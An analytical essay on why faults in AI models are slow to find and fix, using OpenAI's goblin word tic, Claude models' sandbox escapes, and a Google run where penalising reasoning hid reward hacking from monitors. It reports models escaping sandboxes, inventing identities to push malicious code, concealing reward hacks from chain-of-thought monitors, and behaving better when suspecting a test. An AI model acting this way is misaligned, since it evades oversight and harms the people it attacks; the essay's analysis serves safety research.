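OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming, and the company didn't look for the cause until the words became much more common in GPT-5.4.

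The second investigation found that two thirds of all mentions of goblins came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that accounted for 2.5% of responses. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

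That reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy style, but the habit spread. As creature words became more common in that style during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion outside it. OpenAI thinks the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit further.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt in Codex.

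| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Creature words |
|---|---|---|
| How people noticed | Early use and feedback, within three days | A word count after user complaints, then a larger increase several models later |
| How OpenAI looked for the cause | Reviewed the changes in one update | Compared outputs from the same task and found one reward |
| What removed the fault | Restoring the previous version | Changing the reward and data for later models |
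| Delay | About five days | Several months, with GPT-5.5 still affected |

The creature words show why a developer can find the cause of a fault and still have to wait to correct it. Companies start training one model while people are still using another, so a fault found late may already be in the next model. In the meantime, an instruction in the prompt can suppress the fault, but only if someone knows what to forbid.

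Restoring an old version works only if the old version didn't have the fault. OpenAI had a less flattering GPT-4o from the week before. A model that writes predictable passwords may have no such version, because the pattern could come from pretraining and be present in every earlier version.

Both faults were also easy to see once someone looked. Anyone can search a million answers for "goblin", and many users could tell they were being flattered. If a similar accident had made an agent slightly less likely to check for backups, there would have been no odd word to count, and the agent's reports would have looked normal until someone needed a missing file.

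Even dramatic behaviour can go unnoticed for some time, including in tests set up to learn how models behave. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that people took at least several days to detect the behaviour in every case, and weeks or months in some.

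### A large improvement within months

The same models provide good evidence for the reply. Anthropic tests whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. It then measured how often a model used credentials or files outside the sandbox. The results come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

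| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In that time the rate fell by a factor of more than twelve, from about 700 scenarios to fewer than 60. The drop didn't come from reduced capability, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its strongest model for cybersecurity engineering, and it could probably find more ways out than Mythos 5.

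If every known fault shrank this fast, a developer could reasonably tolerate many of them in low-stakes work. But when Anthropic measured these rates, it already knew what behaviour to look for and had placed the credentials and files where it could see whether a model used them. The months between the two versions therefore cover only the time taken to correct a fault that somebody had noticed. The full delay also includes the time before anyone noticed it. Even at a rate of 3.1%, a model that had a thousand such opportunities a day would escape about 31 times.

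### Corrections that hide the fault

Developers may also correct only the part of a fault that they see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of cheating. One form of cheating is *reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

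Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use a training run at Google to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

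| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working well. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts early on, and shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the telltale features, the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

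This correction hid a difference that had been visible. At the start, a rater could usually tell from the reasoning whether a model had cheated. By the end, more than a third of the shortcuts left no sign in the reasoning, so a rater who relied on it might rate such a solution the same as an honest one. Further training on those ratings would not discourage the cheating.

Drawing on recent models, Christiano similarly argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Penalties may not always have this effect, since the sandbox results are consistent with a correction that worked. Developers can reduce the danger by penalising only the model's actions, so that its reasoning remains useful as evidence. But the model will still be rewarded for any shortcut in its actions that graders miss.

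There is some reason to hope that models can't hide much on hard tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi notes that the finished model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning if it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. By default, its reasoning is still readable.

A common way to shorten the correction delay is to have one AI agent monitor another's actions and reasoning and stop it before it does harm. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release.

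### When a model suspects a test

The improvement in Mythos may instead have come from the model recognising the test, behaving well in it and keeping its old habits elsewhere. Two models could get the same low score in the sandbox, one because it no longer tries to escape and the other because it has learned not to try during tests, and the developer could not tell them apart by that score.

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they noticed the test.

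Suppose the sceptical explanation is right, and Mythos 5.2 behaves exactly like Mythos 5 except that it never escapes when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in roughly 92% of the scenarios to lower the escape rate from 39% to 3.1%. This is possible, given that AISI found in one of its own tests that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

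But a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently. Anthropic also examined its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results, which come from a different set of audits but allow a rough comparison with the sandbox.

| Model | Audits in which test awareness shaped a choice | Escapes in the sandbox test |
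|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Test awareness affected Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost equally, yet Mythos 5.1 escaped more than six times as often. Something other than awareness must explain most of that gap, and it could also explain much of the fall in escapes from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2. This comparison is suggestive at best, since a model may react differently to an audit than to a sandbox. In cheema's view, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction.

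A model may also behave worse if it thinks that nothing around it is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

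Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic could compare Mythos 5.2's escape rates in scenarios where it suspected a test and scenarios where it didn't. Similar rates would be a good sign, though the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. Records of real use would be better evidence, but if a difference is hidden, nobody has yet seen anything wrong in those records.

### Choosing the tie-break on purpose

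Because corrections can be slow or miss the problem, a developer might prefer to decide in advance what a model should do when the ratings don't favor any option. The developer could add a small bonus to the score of any output that follows a rule, such as looking for other copies before deleting a folder. With β at 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5, an agent that previously deleted without checking three times as often as it checked first would instead check first about 49 times as often as it deleted without checking.

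The bonus also applies when there isn't a tie. If raters favour the quick option by 62% to 38%, a gap of 0.5, the bonus cancels their preference. They may have had a good reason for it, such as the folder obviously containing temporary files. A smaller bonus would override fewer real preferences, but accidental leanings in the reward model could more easily outweigh it.

A model can ask the user to decide. GitLab (2026), which offers Gemini 4 Argon on its software development platform, says Google trained the model to pause for confirmation before an irreversible step. This is a vendor's description, and GitLab does not report how often users catch mistakes this way.

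The main drawback of asking people to approve a system's decisions is the attention it takes. If a system makes a million decisions a day and asks about each one, at ten seconds per request, people will spend almost 2,800 hours a day answering. If it asks only about deletions, and one decision in 500 is a deletion, the total falls to under six hours. People who get too many requests also tend to approve them without reading them.

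The user must also know something that the rater didn't. "Delete the folder 'old'?" is a useful question if the user remembers what is in it. "This folder holds the only copy of the accounts. Delete it?" is much better, but the agent can ask that only after checking the folder's contents. A user choosing between two random-looking passwords is no more able to judge them than a rater.

If the model chooses randomly between tied options, errors in different cases partly cancel out instead of adding up, and attackers can't prepare for one predictable choice. Random choices also produce evidence, because the records show the results of both options. Suppose an agent chooses at random whether to check before each of 20,000 deletions, and deleting without checking destroys the only copy of something important once in 1,000 times. The developer should eventually see about ten such losses among the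 unchecked deletions and few or none among the checked ones. The low-stakes argument assumes that the system sometimes acts randomly, so that people can compare the results.

Getting this evidence means accepting those ten losses, which a developer who already suspects that checking is safer would struggle to justify. Choosing at random also discards whatever the model has learned from human caution. If the model would otherwise pick the better option 80% of the time, a coin toss raises the error rate from 20% to 50%. As with passwords, the randomness has to come from a program rather than the model.

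An agent can choose reversible actions over irreversible ones. For example, it can move the folder to a holding area, from which the user can restore it, instead of deleting it. This brings the decision closer to the low-stakes case, because the user can fix a mistake in a few minutes instead of losing a firm's accounts. The approach works even if neither the rater nor the agent knows what the folder contains.

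But the user asked for disk space, and a folder in a holding area on the same disk still takes up 40 gigabytes. Moving it to another machine frees the space but costs money and creates a second place private files can leak from. The holding period also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. If the agent empties the area after 30 days and nobody opens the accounts until the annual audit, the deletion can no longer be reversed when someone notices it.

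Some decisions have no reversible option. Suppose an agent postpones a security update because installing it might break something. It can install the update the next day, but it can't undo a break-in that happens overnight.
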